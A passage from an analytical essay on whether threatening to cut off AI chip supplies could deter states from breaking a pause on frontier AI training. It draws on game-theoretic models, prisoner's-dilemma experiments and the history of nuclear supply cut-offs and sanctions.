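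Cooperation with monitoring also has to leave each country better off than racing. In Gan's example, cooperation raises each country's payoff by 1.5 over racing, but monitoring lowers it by 27 times the number of discoveries that inspectors can expect per month of violation. Neither country will therefore accept monitoring that would produce more than about 0.056 discoveries a month.

A 32 per cent chance of discovery deters by making violation a poor bet, but a country that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan notes that lowering this success rate needs more monitoring. Cutting it to 10 per cent would take six times as much, over three times what either country will pay for. Deterrence therefore depends on judging the violator's payoffs correctly. If a follower privately valued success at 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a 50 per cent chance of discovery, and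 monitoring designed for 3.2 would leave it with roughly a two-in-three chance of success.

The window also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the gap between the two countries' systems is unchanged. The window falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32 per cent. At month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months, this starts to cost more than cooperation is worth, and cooperation is no longer supportable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. By comparison, Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified pause between the United States and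 China, would last five years.

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because it gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it catches up. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to close the same gap. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, no agreement between two such countries could start.

Gan's model is of limited use to a chip seller, partly because the game ends if nobody discovers a violation in time. The model therefore omits any later punishment, including cutting off chips to a successful violator, which is the penalty in dispute.

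Gan also treats the follower's advantage as decisive as soon as it overtakes the frozen leader. If decisive instead meant being first to reach the model's most advanced level, an AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, the follower's violation would not be decisive in this calibration. The leader would get there first, in month 39.6, even if it waited out the full 36-month pause. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. This supports the reply that a violator needs chips after its forbidden run, since the follower takes the lead and then loses it for lack of computing power.

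The threat to restart in Gan's model is not always believable either, because the leader would also have to survive the dangerous race that follows. In Gan's simulation, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 40 per cent in the table. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan describes the national values and monitoring costs as illustrative, so these dates show how the parts of an agreement interact and do not predict how long one would last.

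### Unequal rivals and a moratorium

Gan's two countries have equal stakes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard competing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. Each state either races or pauses. In this model, a state that pauses takes maximum precautions but can still win, only more slowly. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that hits both.

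A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − A, and a catastrophe costs C. The winner's advantage, A, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If the other side pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (A/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

where L is its chance of losing if both sides act alike. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formula it determines how much a lead in capability matters, since one side always wins.

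For equal rivals with A = 1 and σ = 0.1, each will pause if the other does, provided it thinks C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, is above 1.6. A state will pause while its rival races only if C is above 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Below 1.6, both race.

Unequal rivals can reach opposite decisions. Suppose the frontrunner's lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both act alike. It will pause even against a racing laggard once C exceeds 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard will race unless C exceeds 3.6, because it expects little from a mutual pause. If both put C at 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

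This result is uncomfortable for chip sellers because the buyers who depend most on foreign chips are often behind, and in the model being behind makes a forbidden run look more attractive. But the model also gives the laggard the same boost from racing however far behind it is, which may exaggerate its chances.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public see catastrophe as worse than they used to. Their evidence is open letters, polls and government initiatives from 2023 onwards, which show concern but not how that concern compares with the value of winning. They also acknowledge that their game is a single round that stops when one side succeeds. The game includes no detection or punishment, so it describes the temptation to race more than the enforcement of a pause.

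### Races without an agreement

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race with no agreement. Two states of different capability each choose how much to invest in safety, and each unit invested reduces that state's performance by one unit. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 1 minus a measure of enmity, and a disaster leaves both with 0. Decisiveness is how reliably a small lead in performance produces victory.

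Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners on safety helps a competitor more when a small lead settles the race. Rivals both cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close in capability, and compete less hard if they learn that they are far apart. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, with enmity at 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 on the capability scale chooses a safety level of only 0.33, which means a 67 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. With a lead of 0.9 or more, it chooses full safety.

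Governed chips would reveal this kind of information because they report roughly how much computing each side is doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness makes the race safer at low and moderate decisiveness and more dangerous at high decisiveness. In their plotted example, the effect reverses at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Reports that reassure governments in ordinary times could therefore alarm them if they came to believe one training run would settle the contest.

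A wide gap is safer in this model than in Roussel and colleagues' model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also finds that a laggard that is not very capable holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. So the theory does not settle whether a buyer that is far behind is more likely to gamble.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two sides that are already racing and must each decide whether to deploy first. Let π be the chance that the technology is safe, V its value, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss from a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other side expects −(1 − π)D because it suffers the same catastrophe. The catastrophe term cancels, so deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π.

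With π = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 100, a state will rush to deploy for any prize above 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 26.25. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper threshold to about 251 but leaves the lower one at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making states less willing to rush.

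This seems to contradict Aarne and Petrie, whose agreement depends on fear of catastrophe. But their states avoid the catastrophe by cooperating, whereas in Tan's game the rival will deploy anyway. Tan draws the same contrast with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore keep states from starting a race, but it has much less effect on a state that believes the race is already under way. Only a penalty that falls on the violator alone, such as supply denial, would still influence such a state.

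### The winner's prize

These models produce very different results, partly because their assumptions about the prize differ. The table shows the prize as the value of a safe win divided by the value of cooperating, pausing, or racing at full safety.

| Model | Size of the prize | What restrains a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | 1.5 in the main example; 2 to 10 if states value resources in proportion | The other side races too |
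| Gan | 1.67 (5 against 3) | The other side restarts if it finds out in time |
| Roussel and colleagues | 2 for equal rivals when the winner takes everything; about 8 for a laggard with a 12% chance | Fear of catastrophe |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | 1.8 for equal rivals with enmity at 0.9 | Fear of disaster |
| Tan | No cooperative outcome; the loser gets almost nothing | Only the cost of deploying |

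For equal rivals the prize can hardly exceed 2, because if cooperation gives each side half of what is at stake, or an even chance of all of it, winning can at most double its share. Gan's figure approaches 2 as control becomes more valuable but never exceeds it. Prizes of 8 or 10 arise when a state expects only a small share from cooperating. The same effect appears in Gan's variations. If the leader would win 60 per cent of control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the agreement, and cooperation ends in month 2.9 instead of 18.9.

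A prize of 10 may therefore require only a government that thinks the existing order leaves it a tenth of what it could have. It does not require a belief in miraculous technology. A large, satisfied power might hold the same view of what AI can do but have little reason to gamble.

### Supply denial in the payoffs

Suppose the leader in Gan's model also sells the follower its chips, and a cut-off deprives the follower of 30 per cent of the value of cooperation, or 0.75. If the follower suffers this loss only when the leader discovers it in time, its payoff after discovery drops from 1.0 to 0.25. The chance of discovery needed to deter it then falls from 32 to 24 per cent. The agreement can therefore work with a window as short as about 4.9 months instead of 6.89, so cooperation can be sustained until roughly month 28.

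If the cut-off would hurt a successful violator just as much, success is worth 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from cooperating. In this example, the violator's continuing need for chips is then enough to deter it even if the seller discovers the violation late, provided the seller is still willing to refuse sales when it finds out.

Suppose instead that the prize is larger, with control worth 40, and that the follower can expect only a tenth of it under the agreement. Cooperation is then worth 4.3 to the follower, an open race 2.2 and a successful violation 32. The leader would need a 93 per cent chance of timely discovery to deter a violation. A cut-off that lowers the follower's payoff by 30 per cent of the value of cooperation reduces this to 89 per cent, and the figure barely changes if the cut-off also hurts a successful violator. The threat of a cut-off therefore adds a lot to an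 agreement between near-equals but very little to one with a weak, ambitious buyer.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a loser's payoff is already 0, so a cut-off can matter only by hurting the winner or making victory less likely. If U(W) = 2, P(doom) = 0.1 and a defector has a 70 per cent chance of winning, defection is worth 1.26. If the winner remains fully dependent on the chip supply and loses 0.3, defection is still worth 1.07, so the defector goes ahead. If the chip shortage instead lowers the defector's chance of winning to 55 per cent, defection is worth 0.99 and the defector complies.

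It therefore matters how much a cut-off would slow a violator, and Gan's calibration suggests the effect would be small. Slowing the follower's own research by 25 per cent, as a stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader's methods lengthens that time to 14.9 months. These restrictions apply from the start, so refusing to supply chips only after discovering a violation would presumably cause less delay. The estimated delay would be longer for a follower that relied less on copying, but such a follower also catches up faster.

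Supply denial can be a more credible threat than Gan's punishment, in which the leader restarts its own programme. A leader that fears a catastrophic race may not dare to restart, but refusing to sell chips does not add to that danger.

Timing also matters, because withholding chips can deter racing only if the shortage takes effect before the contest ends. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, racing gives the laggard an advantage of 0.15 on the capability scale. If the seller responds to racing by withholding chips, and this removes half of the advantage, the cost of catastrophe at which the laggard prefers to pause drops from 3.6 to 2.1. If it removes all of the advantage, the laggard has no reason to race, however large the prize.

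Refusing chips to a laggard that complies has the opposite effect. Doubling the frontrunner's lead from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the laggard's threshold from 2.8 to 3.6, because a state that is further behind gains less from pausing. Standing export restrictions can therefore undermine the threat of a cut-off, because they leave the buyer with less to lose and a smaller share of the existing order.

In Tan's game, a cut-off raises the prize needed to justify deploying first by the amount the winner would still lose from the cut-off. If that loss were 5, the threshold in the example above would rise from 1.25 to 6.25. If victory freed the winner from its suppliers, the threshold would stay at 1.25.

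Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain that resembles a supply relationship more closely than any of these games does. The leader shares some of its discoveries as long as the laggard does not pursue one particular technology. The bargain can be self-enforcing, because a laggard that breaks it loses access to those discoveries. But when the rewards of technological dominance are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

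## Experiments and exercises on cooperation that may end

If the theory of the shadow of the future is right, people should cooperate less when later dealings matter less. Economists have tested this for decades, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same pair plays several rounds, each can punish the other's defection by defecting in a later round.

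### Random and fixed endings

People might cooperate more in long games because the games are long, and not because they fear punishment. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, ran an experiment that separated the two explanations. The 390 participants, undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, earned about $19 each for roughly an hour. They played anonymously through computers and never met the same partner in more than one match. In half of the sessions, a die rolled after each round decided whether the match went on, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so matches lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other half, the students knew that a match would last exactly one, two or four rounds.

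The table gives the share of students who cooperated, leaving out the first three matches of each kind, when they were still learning.

| Expected length | Random ending, first round | Random ending, round 2 or 4 | Fixed ending, first round | Fixed ending, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 9% | – | 10% | – |
| Two rounds | 31% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Four rounds | 46% | 35% | 35% | 11% |

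In the last round of a four-round match, students cooperated about as rarely as students who met only once. When the match ended at random, 35 per cent still cooperated in the fourth round, because there might be a fifth. Students who knew when the match would stop also cooperated less from the first round on.

A second comparison is closer to the chip seller's problem, because the penalty stays the same while the temptation grows. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, and in both, each player earned 30 points a round less under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. A player who defected against a cooperating partner gained 25 points in one set and 35 in the other. With a continuation probability of 1/2, the expected later losses total 30 points, so the threat of punishment can outweigh a gain of 25 but not one of 35. Both players cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds when the gain was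 25 and in 3 per cent when it was 35.

An extra ten points, worth five cents, nearly eliminated mutual cooperation. But mutual cooperation was uncommon even when the threat was large enough in theory to sustain it.

The temptation to defect can also rise during an existing relationship. In an experiment by Fréchette and Yuksel (2014), the payoffs changed partway through a session, so that the threat of punishment could no longer sustain steady mutual cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) report in their survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, that cooperation then fell quickly and by a large amount, even though participants had cooperated earlier.

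### Why a sufficient threat can fail

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. By the seventh match, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when punishment could in theory sustain cooperation, and 14 per cent when it could not. Even when punishment could in theory sustain cooperation, nearly everyone cooperated in some games and almost nobody did in others.

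Much of the difference comes from what a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects. The theory of a sufficient threat ignores this loss, because it assumes that the other player is cooperating. Real players can't be sure of that. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore use a measure of how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before it pays to do the same. It compares two simple strategies, always defecting, and cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for good. If g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector (both as multiples of the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection), and δ is the continuation probability, the required confidence is

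(1−δ)ℓ / [1 − (1−δ)(1+g−ℓ)].

In one game in the survey, g and ℓ were both 1/3 and δ was 0.875, so a player needed to be only about 5 per cent confident, and cooperation was very high. In another, δ was 0.75, g was 1 and ℓ was 8. Punishment could still sustain cooperation in theory, but a player needed to be 80 per cent confident, and cooperation was very low.

For a chip buyer, ℓ is the loss from being overtaken by a rival that secretly carries out the forbidden run while the buyer complies. If one run could be decisive, that loss is very large.

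### How cooperation unravels before a known end

Backward reasoning predicts that no one will cooperate when both players know which round is last. Experimental subjects usually cooperate at first, but earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether they learn to stop with experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five of those studies and ran a new experiment with undergraduates at New York University.

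Each subject played 20 or 30 matches, with a new partner for each. Each player earned 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In the easier version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the harder version, the defector got 87 and the cooperator got 5. Matches lasted four or eight rounds, and each subject played only one version at one length.

| Payoff for defecting on a cooperator | Rounds | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
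|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 8 | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| 63 | 4 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| 87 | 8 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| 87 | 4 | 29% | 20% | 3% |

Last-round cooperation almost disappeared in every version, but first-round cooperation varied from 20 to 88 per cent. The two middle rows are nearly the same because the experimenters chose payoffs that made the longer match offset the larger temptation. In a match of H rounds, the required confidence is ℓ/[(H−1)+ℓ−g], which is 41 per cent in both rows. Embrey and colleagues conclude that people cooperate more in longer matches because cooperation is worth more there, not because they struggle to reason back through more rounds.

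Subjects gradually learned to cooperate up to some chosen round and then defect. Anyone who expects a partner to defect in round seven does best by defecting in round six, so cooperation breaks down earlier over time. This happened slowly in the easier eight-round version, where the most common point of breakdown moved one round earlier for every ten matches. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches with a learning model fitted to each subject, first-round cooperation in this version was still above 80 per cent, but in the other three versions it quickly fell below 10 per cent.

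A similar process could affect an agreement on AI if governments came to expect a decisive run around a certain date. The experiments suggest that cooperation can last a long time if it is valuable enough and the expected end is far away, but even in the most favourable version it nearly always failed in the final round.

Governments also decide in groups, and groups may be quicker to cheat. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee (2016) in which teams of two defected earlier than individuals and cooperation unravelled faster. In their discussions, the teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing. In a longer and more encouraging study by Mao and colleagues (2017), 94 people recruited online played up to 400 ten-round matches over 20 weekdays. With experience, players began defecting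 earlier in each match, but this shift mostly stopped after a week, and about 40 per cent of players never defected first, even when this cost them a good deal.

### Speed and certainty of detection

In most of these games, each player sees what the other did as soon as the round ends. An inspector of AI chips might have to wait weeks, and might then find only ambiguous traces of tampering.

Friedman and Oprea (2012) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma either in eight separate rounds or in continuous time, where they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and earned points as time passed. Subjects cooperated much more in continuous time. Friedman and Oprea argue that a quick response leaves little profit for whoever defects first, so players have little reason to defect early just because the game will end. A chip seller's quick response would have the same effect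 only if it took away what the violator had gained.

Uncertainty about what the other side did can also reduce cooperation. In an experiment with 16 subjects, Feinberg and Snyder (2002) occasionally replaced both players' earnings with the lowest payoff, so a bad result might come from chance or from a partner's defection. Subjects cooperated in 68 per cent of their choices when the experimenters later revealed which results they had altered, and in 21 per cent when they did not. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that it is unclear whether cooperation could in theory be sustained in this game.

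Moderate errors seem to do less harm when other conditions favour cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues (2015) ran repeated games in which players had little to gain from defecting and each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. In the last four matches, 61 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when they received private signals about their partner's choice that were wrong 10 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent when everyone saw the actual choices.

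Players adapt to unreliable signals by becoming more tolerant. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) found that many waited for two or three bad signals before punishing, or returned to cooperation after a period of punishment. This tolerance is sensible in an ordinary trading relationship because it keeps one false alarm from ruining a profitable arrangement. It is risky against a breakout, because a seller that waits for a third suspicious inspection before stopping sales may give the violator enough time to finish the run.

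### What students can show about governments

The stakes in these experiments are tiny. In Dal Bó's experiment, a player whose partner defected lost 12.5 cents by cooperating, and no laboratory can offer stakes comparable to control over the future of AI. The subjects also act alone and anonymously, and they know the exact payoffs and continuation probability, which a government has to guess.

The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often states would cheat. The direction of the effects is more useful. Across 15 papers by different researchers, with different instructions and payoffs, cooperation rose with the chance of later dealings and fell with the temptation to defect. Dal Bó also found that economics majors defected more than other students when cooperation could not be sustained in theory, but behaved much like them when it could, so people trained to think strategically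 still took future dealings into account.

A more serious difficulty is that the prospect of future rounds has only a weak effect the first time people play. For a game with g and ℓ both equal to 0.5, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate the following rates of first-round cooperation.

| Continuation probability | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
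| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In the first match, a much longer future raises cooperation by 13 percentage points, and by the fifteenth it raises it by 61. A government considering a breakout would be in its first match, and probably its only one. If it behaved like an inexperienced student, a threat to its future supply would deter it less than the theory predicts, but expecting an early end would also tempt it less. Governments have advisers who can work out the consequences in advance, so they may behave more like experienced players, but experiments with students cannot show whether they do.

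### When one move changes everything afterwards

A repeated prisoner's dilemma also differs from a breakout because defecting cannot remove the partner's ability to punish. A student who defects in round three faces the same partner in round four, and the partner can punish as easily as before. The match ends by a die roll or a fixed rule, never because someone defected. These games therefore test whether people cheat when few rounds are likely to remain, but not whether they cheat to escape punishment.

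The centipede game comes a little closer, because either player can end it. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. Stopping earns a player more than letting the other player stop on the next turn, but less than stopping two turns later. If both players reason backward from the last turn, the first player should stop immediately. Embrey and colleagues report that in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiments (1992), fewer than 10 per cent did so even after ten games, and fewer than 2 per cent in a longer version. But in this game, waiting makes the total prize bigger. A government that fears being overtaken expects its chance of gaining a decisive advantage to shrink, so it has less reason to wait.

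A small change to Dal Bó's game would bring it closer to the chip buyer's decision. Suppose a defector has a probability p of disarming the partner for the rest of the match. With a continuation probability of 3/4, three more rounds follow on average. If a successful defector keeps earning the cooperative payoff of 75 points, defecting brings an immediate gain of 25 points and an expected later loss of 90(1−p), so defection has the higher expected payoff once p exceeds 72 per cent. If success instead brings 100 points in every later round, the threshold falls to 39 per cent. Varying p and the prize separately would show whether people respond to the chance of escaping punishment or mainly to the size of what they could win.

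Tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts act out a crisis in assigned roles, can use better-informed players and a more realistic prize. But the organisers decide whether a forbidden run succeeds, and a group that plays once gives no comparison. To test supply denial, organisers would have to run the same scenario with several groups, changing only whether the seller can cut off chips and whether the winner still needs them. They would also need to record how likely each team thought it was to win, since a team might hold back because it feared the penalty or because it doubted that the run would work.

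## What past supply cut-offs deterred

Past supply cut-offs are better evidence about supply denial than laboratory experiments in which students risk a few cents, although the cases are few and differ in many ways. Governments and companies have risked losing reactor fuel, arms and computer chips, sometimes over decisions they considered vital to their survival.

A past cut-off is a fair test of deterrence only if the supplier threatened it before the buyer acted and the buyer could have avoided it by complying. Several well-known cut-offs do not meet these conditions. In some, the supplier chose the penalty only after the buyer had acted, and in others it restricted sales whatever the buyer did.

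### Fuel for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and to supply its fuel for thirty years. According to Business India (1993), General Electric built two 210-megawatt reactors, which began commercial operation in October 1969. They ran on uranium enriched to 2.4 per cent, which India could not make on a large scale, so the station depended on a foreign supplier.

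In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on rules for nuclear trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, the United States halted its own nuclear exports to India a few years later and pressed other countries to do the same. Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978, and an American embargo left India's Tarapur nuclear power plant short of spare parts.

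The United States was slower to stop the fuel. President Carter used waivers to continue shipments after the 1978 law, and in 1980 the U.S. Senate held two days of hearings on whether to export another 38 tons. By 1982 the American government could no longer deliver. India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of parliament, that Washington had proposed in July that France take over as supplier. French fuel arrived the following May.

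Stopping fuel deliveries completely would have carried a risk for the United States, because the supply agreement also restricted what India could do with the used fuel, which contains plutonium. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief from an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, urged Washington to suspend the French deliveries until India promised to meet its obligations. Washington could threaten to withhold fuel only while there was fuel left to deliver, and the brief warned that it would lose this remedy when the agreement ended in 1993. In India's view, the plutonium would then be free of restrictions. Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* criticizes Washington for hardly using the controls attached to its exports, although it was India's largest nuclear supplier.

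France ended its deliveries of enriched uranium in 1993 because India would not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. *France stops supply of uranium* (Down To Earth, 1993) reports that some Indian officials thought this was a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while others insisted that it would not derail the nuclear programme. India did not sign, and it found other ways to fuel its reactors. It had enough enriched uranium in stock to last until about 1995, experimented with fuel containing recovered plutonium, and later bought fuel from China and Russia. In May 1998 it carried out five nuclear tests.

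In 2005 President Bush promised India full cooperation on civil nuclear energy, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from some of its rules, even though India still had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept some of its nuclear material outside inspections. France signed a cooperation agreement with India that same month, and Russia signed one in December. A French company then supplied 300 tons of uranium. American companies had not started nuclear trade with India by mid-2012, mainly because an Indian law exposed reactor suppliers to claims after an accident.

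Suppliers had not yet agreed to cut off supply as a penalty when India carried out its 1974 explosion, so the explosion does not show that such a threat failed. The following decades are more informative, because suppliers restricted trade with India throughout them without persuading it to give up its weapons option. India's leaders wanted that option because of China and Pakistan, and two modest reactors mattered much less to them. Even during talks on restoring supply, India resisted a new threat of the same kind. The American text would have ended cooperation if India tested again, and World Nuclear News' *Sticking points in US-India talks* quotes the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission as objecting that its voluntary moratorium "cannot become a bilateral legality".

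### Pakistan and the waivers

Pakistan depended much more on the United States, which supplied it with arms, aid and credit. It also had more to gain from a bomb, because it had lost a war to India in 1971 and feared a nuclear-armed neighbour. In the 1960s Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later led the country, said Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get a bomb of their own.

American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 did not stop Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so the Carter and Reagan administrations overlooked the programme and provided military aid. The United States cut off this aid in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

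The 1998 nuclear tests by India and Pakistan come closest to a fair trial of whether threatening a cut-off works. A 1994 law had increased American penalties for any state outside the recognised nuclear powers that set off a nuclear device, so both knew roughly what to expect. India tested on 11 and 13 May. Pakistan claimed five tests on 28 May and another on 30 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries and lifted some of them that November. It waived most of the rest on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

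A cut-off deters much less if the buyer expects it to end within a few years. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a three-year loss counts for only 27 per cent as much as a permanent one. In the model of one forbidden run (with W = 2 and λ = 0), if the buyer expects a waiver after three years instead of a permanent cut-off, K falls from 0.3 to 0.08 and the critical success chance from 23 to 7.5 per cent. If the buyer expected to wait 34 years, as India did between its first explosion and its exemption, the threat would be almost as strong as that of a permanent cut-off.

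The political scientist Timothy Peterson argues that if the United States has recently backed down against one resistant state, the next target infers that US threats are probably empty and is less likely to give in (summarised in PoliSciData's *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*). A chip seller that made an exception for a strategically useful customer could therefore weaken its threats against other customers.

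### States that gave up

South Korea and Taiwan both started nuclear weapons programmes and stopped under American pressure. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withdraw support from South Korea's civilian reactor programme and warned that the wider alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan, which relied on American arms and reactor fuel, halted its plutonium work later in the decade and again in 1988, when the United States found that the work had resumed.

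Nuclear weapons would have had real value for both countries, since South Korea faced an armed enemy across its border and Taiwan faced a nuclear-armed China. But both relied on the United States for their defence and much of their trade, and a few crude bombs could not have replaced that. In the model, λ was close to 1, because they would have depended on the United States almost as much if they had succeeded as if they had failed.

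Their programmes were also some way from producing a weapon when the United States intervened, so the threat could stop the work itself. Neither state suffered a lasting cut-off. Bell (2023) adds West Germany and Sweden to the friendly states that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up their programmes. Because the record includes persuasion, it is hard to say how much of the result came from threats.

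### Miller's study of nonproliferation sanctions

A list of sanctioned states gives a misleading impression of how well sanctions work, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The political scientist Nicholas Miller studied this problem in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), combining statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

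Miller finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. Laws that Congress passed in the 1970s made sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons much more likely, so leaders considering a programme could expect a penalty. States that depended heavily on American trade, aid or troops had the most to lose, so they decided not to start. The states that went ahead had little to lose, and sanctions rarely made them stop.

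In Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases once a programme had started. In a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019, *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9*), Matthew Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging traffic laws by the drivers who get tickets, which leaves out drivers who slow down because they fear a fine.

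The distortion can be large. Suppose forty states want a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters thirty, the other ten go ahead, and sanctions later persuade one of the ten to stop. The official record would show a success rate of 10 per cent, even though 31 of the forty states, or 78 per cent, have no programme.

The pattern over time fits this account. Nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller also notes that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s.

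Sanctions can still end an existing programme if they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, so they had not allowed for it. Case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan in Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, also support the conclusion that a credible threat can stop a programme if the state is dependent and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. Sanctions can also surprise a state by being much harsher than it expected, such as when many countries impose them instead of one. Miller uses this to explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down.

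The main difficulty is that other things changed in the same decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports a few years later. Fuhrmann and another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, both doubt that one can fully separate the effects of these changes from those of American law. Miller replies that the treaty alone was not enough, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, and that export controls would not explain why American allies in particular stopped trying.

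Macdonald also notes that Miller infers what governments believed mainly from what they did. Taiwan, for example, may have believed the American threats and continued anyway, either because it expected Washington to abandon it regardless or because it thought it could hide the work. Miller concedes that more evidence from inside these governments would have helped. The statistics therefore show that dependent states held back, but not how many did so because they feared losing supplies.

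Jayita Sarkar, a historian in the same discussion, thinks Miller gives American policy too much credit, since Washington made exceptions for India, Pakistan, Iraq and Israel. Sarkar (2018), in *Whack-A-Mole*, also finds that American efforts between 1974 and 1978 to stop France and West Germany from selling nuclear technology to countries such as Pakistan and Brazil were only partly successful. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but says there are no clear cases of European governments exporting the most sensitive technology after 1980. On Miller's account, the suppliers still took several years to act together. A chip buyer planning a single training run would not need a gap in enforcement that long.

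Miller's results suggest that the threat of a chip cut-off could deter most buyers but fail with a few. Stopping 31 of 40 states from getting the bomb is a considerable success, because nine extra nuclear powers are better than 40. But if one forbidden training run could bring a decisive advantage, a single buyer that goes ahead would defeat the policy. According to Miller's theory, that buyer would be a state with little to lose from a cut-off because it has already learned to do without the supplier.

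### The promise to resume supply

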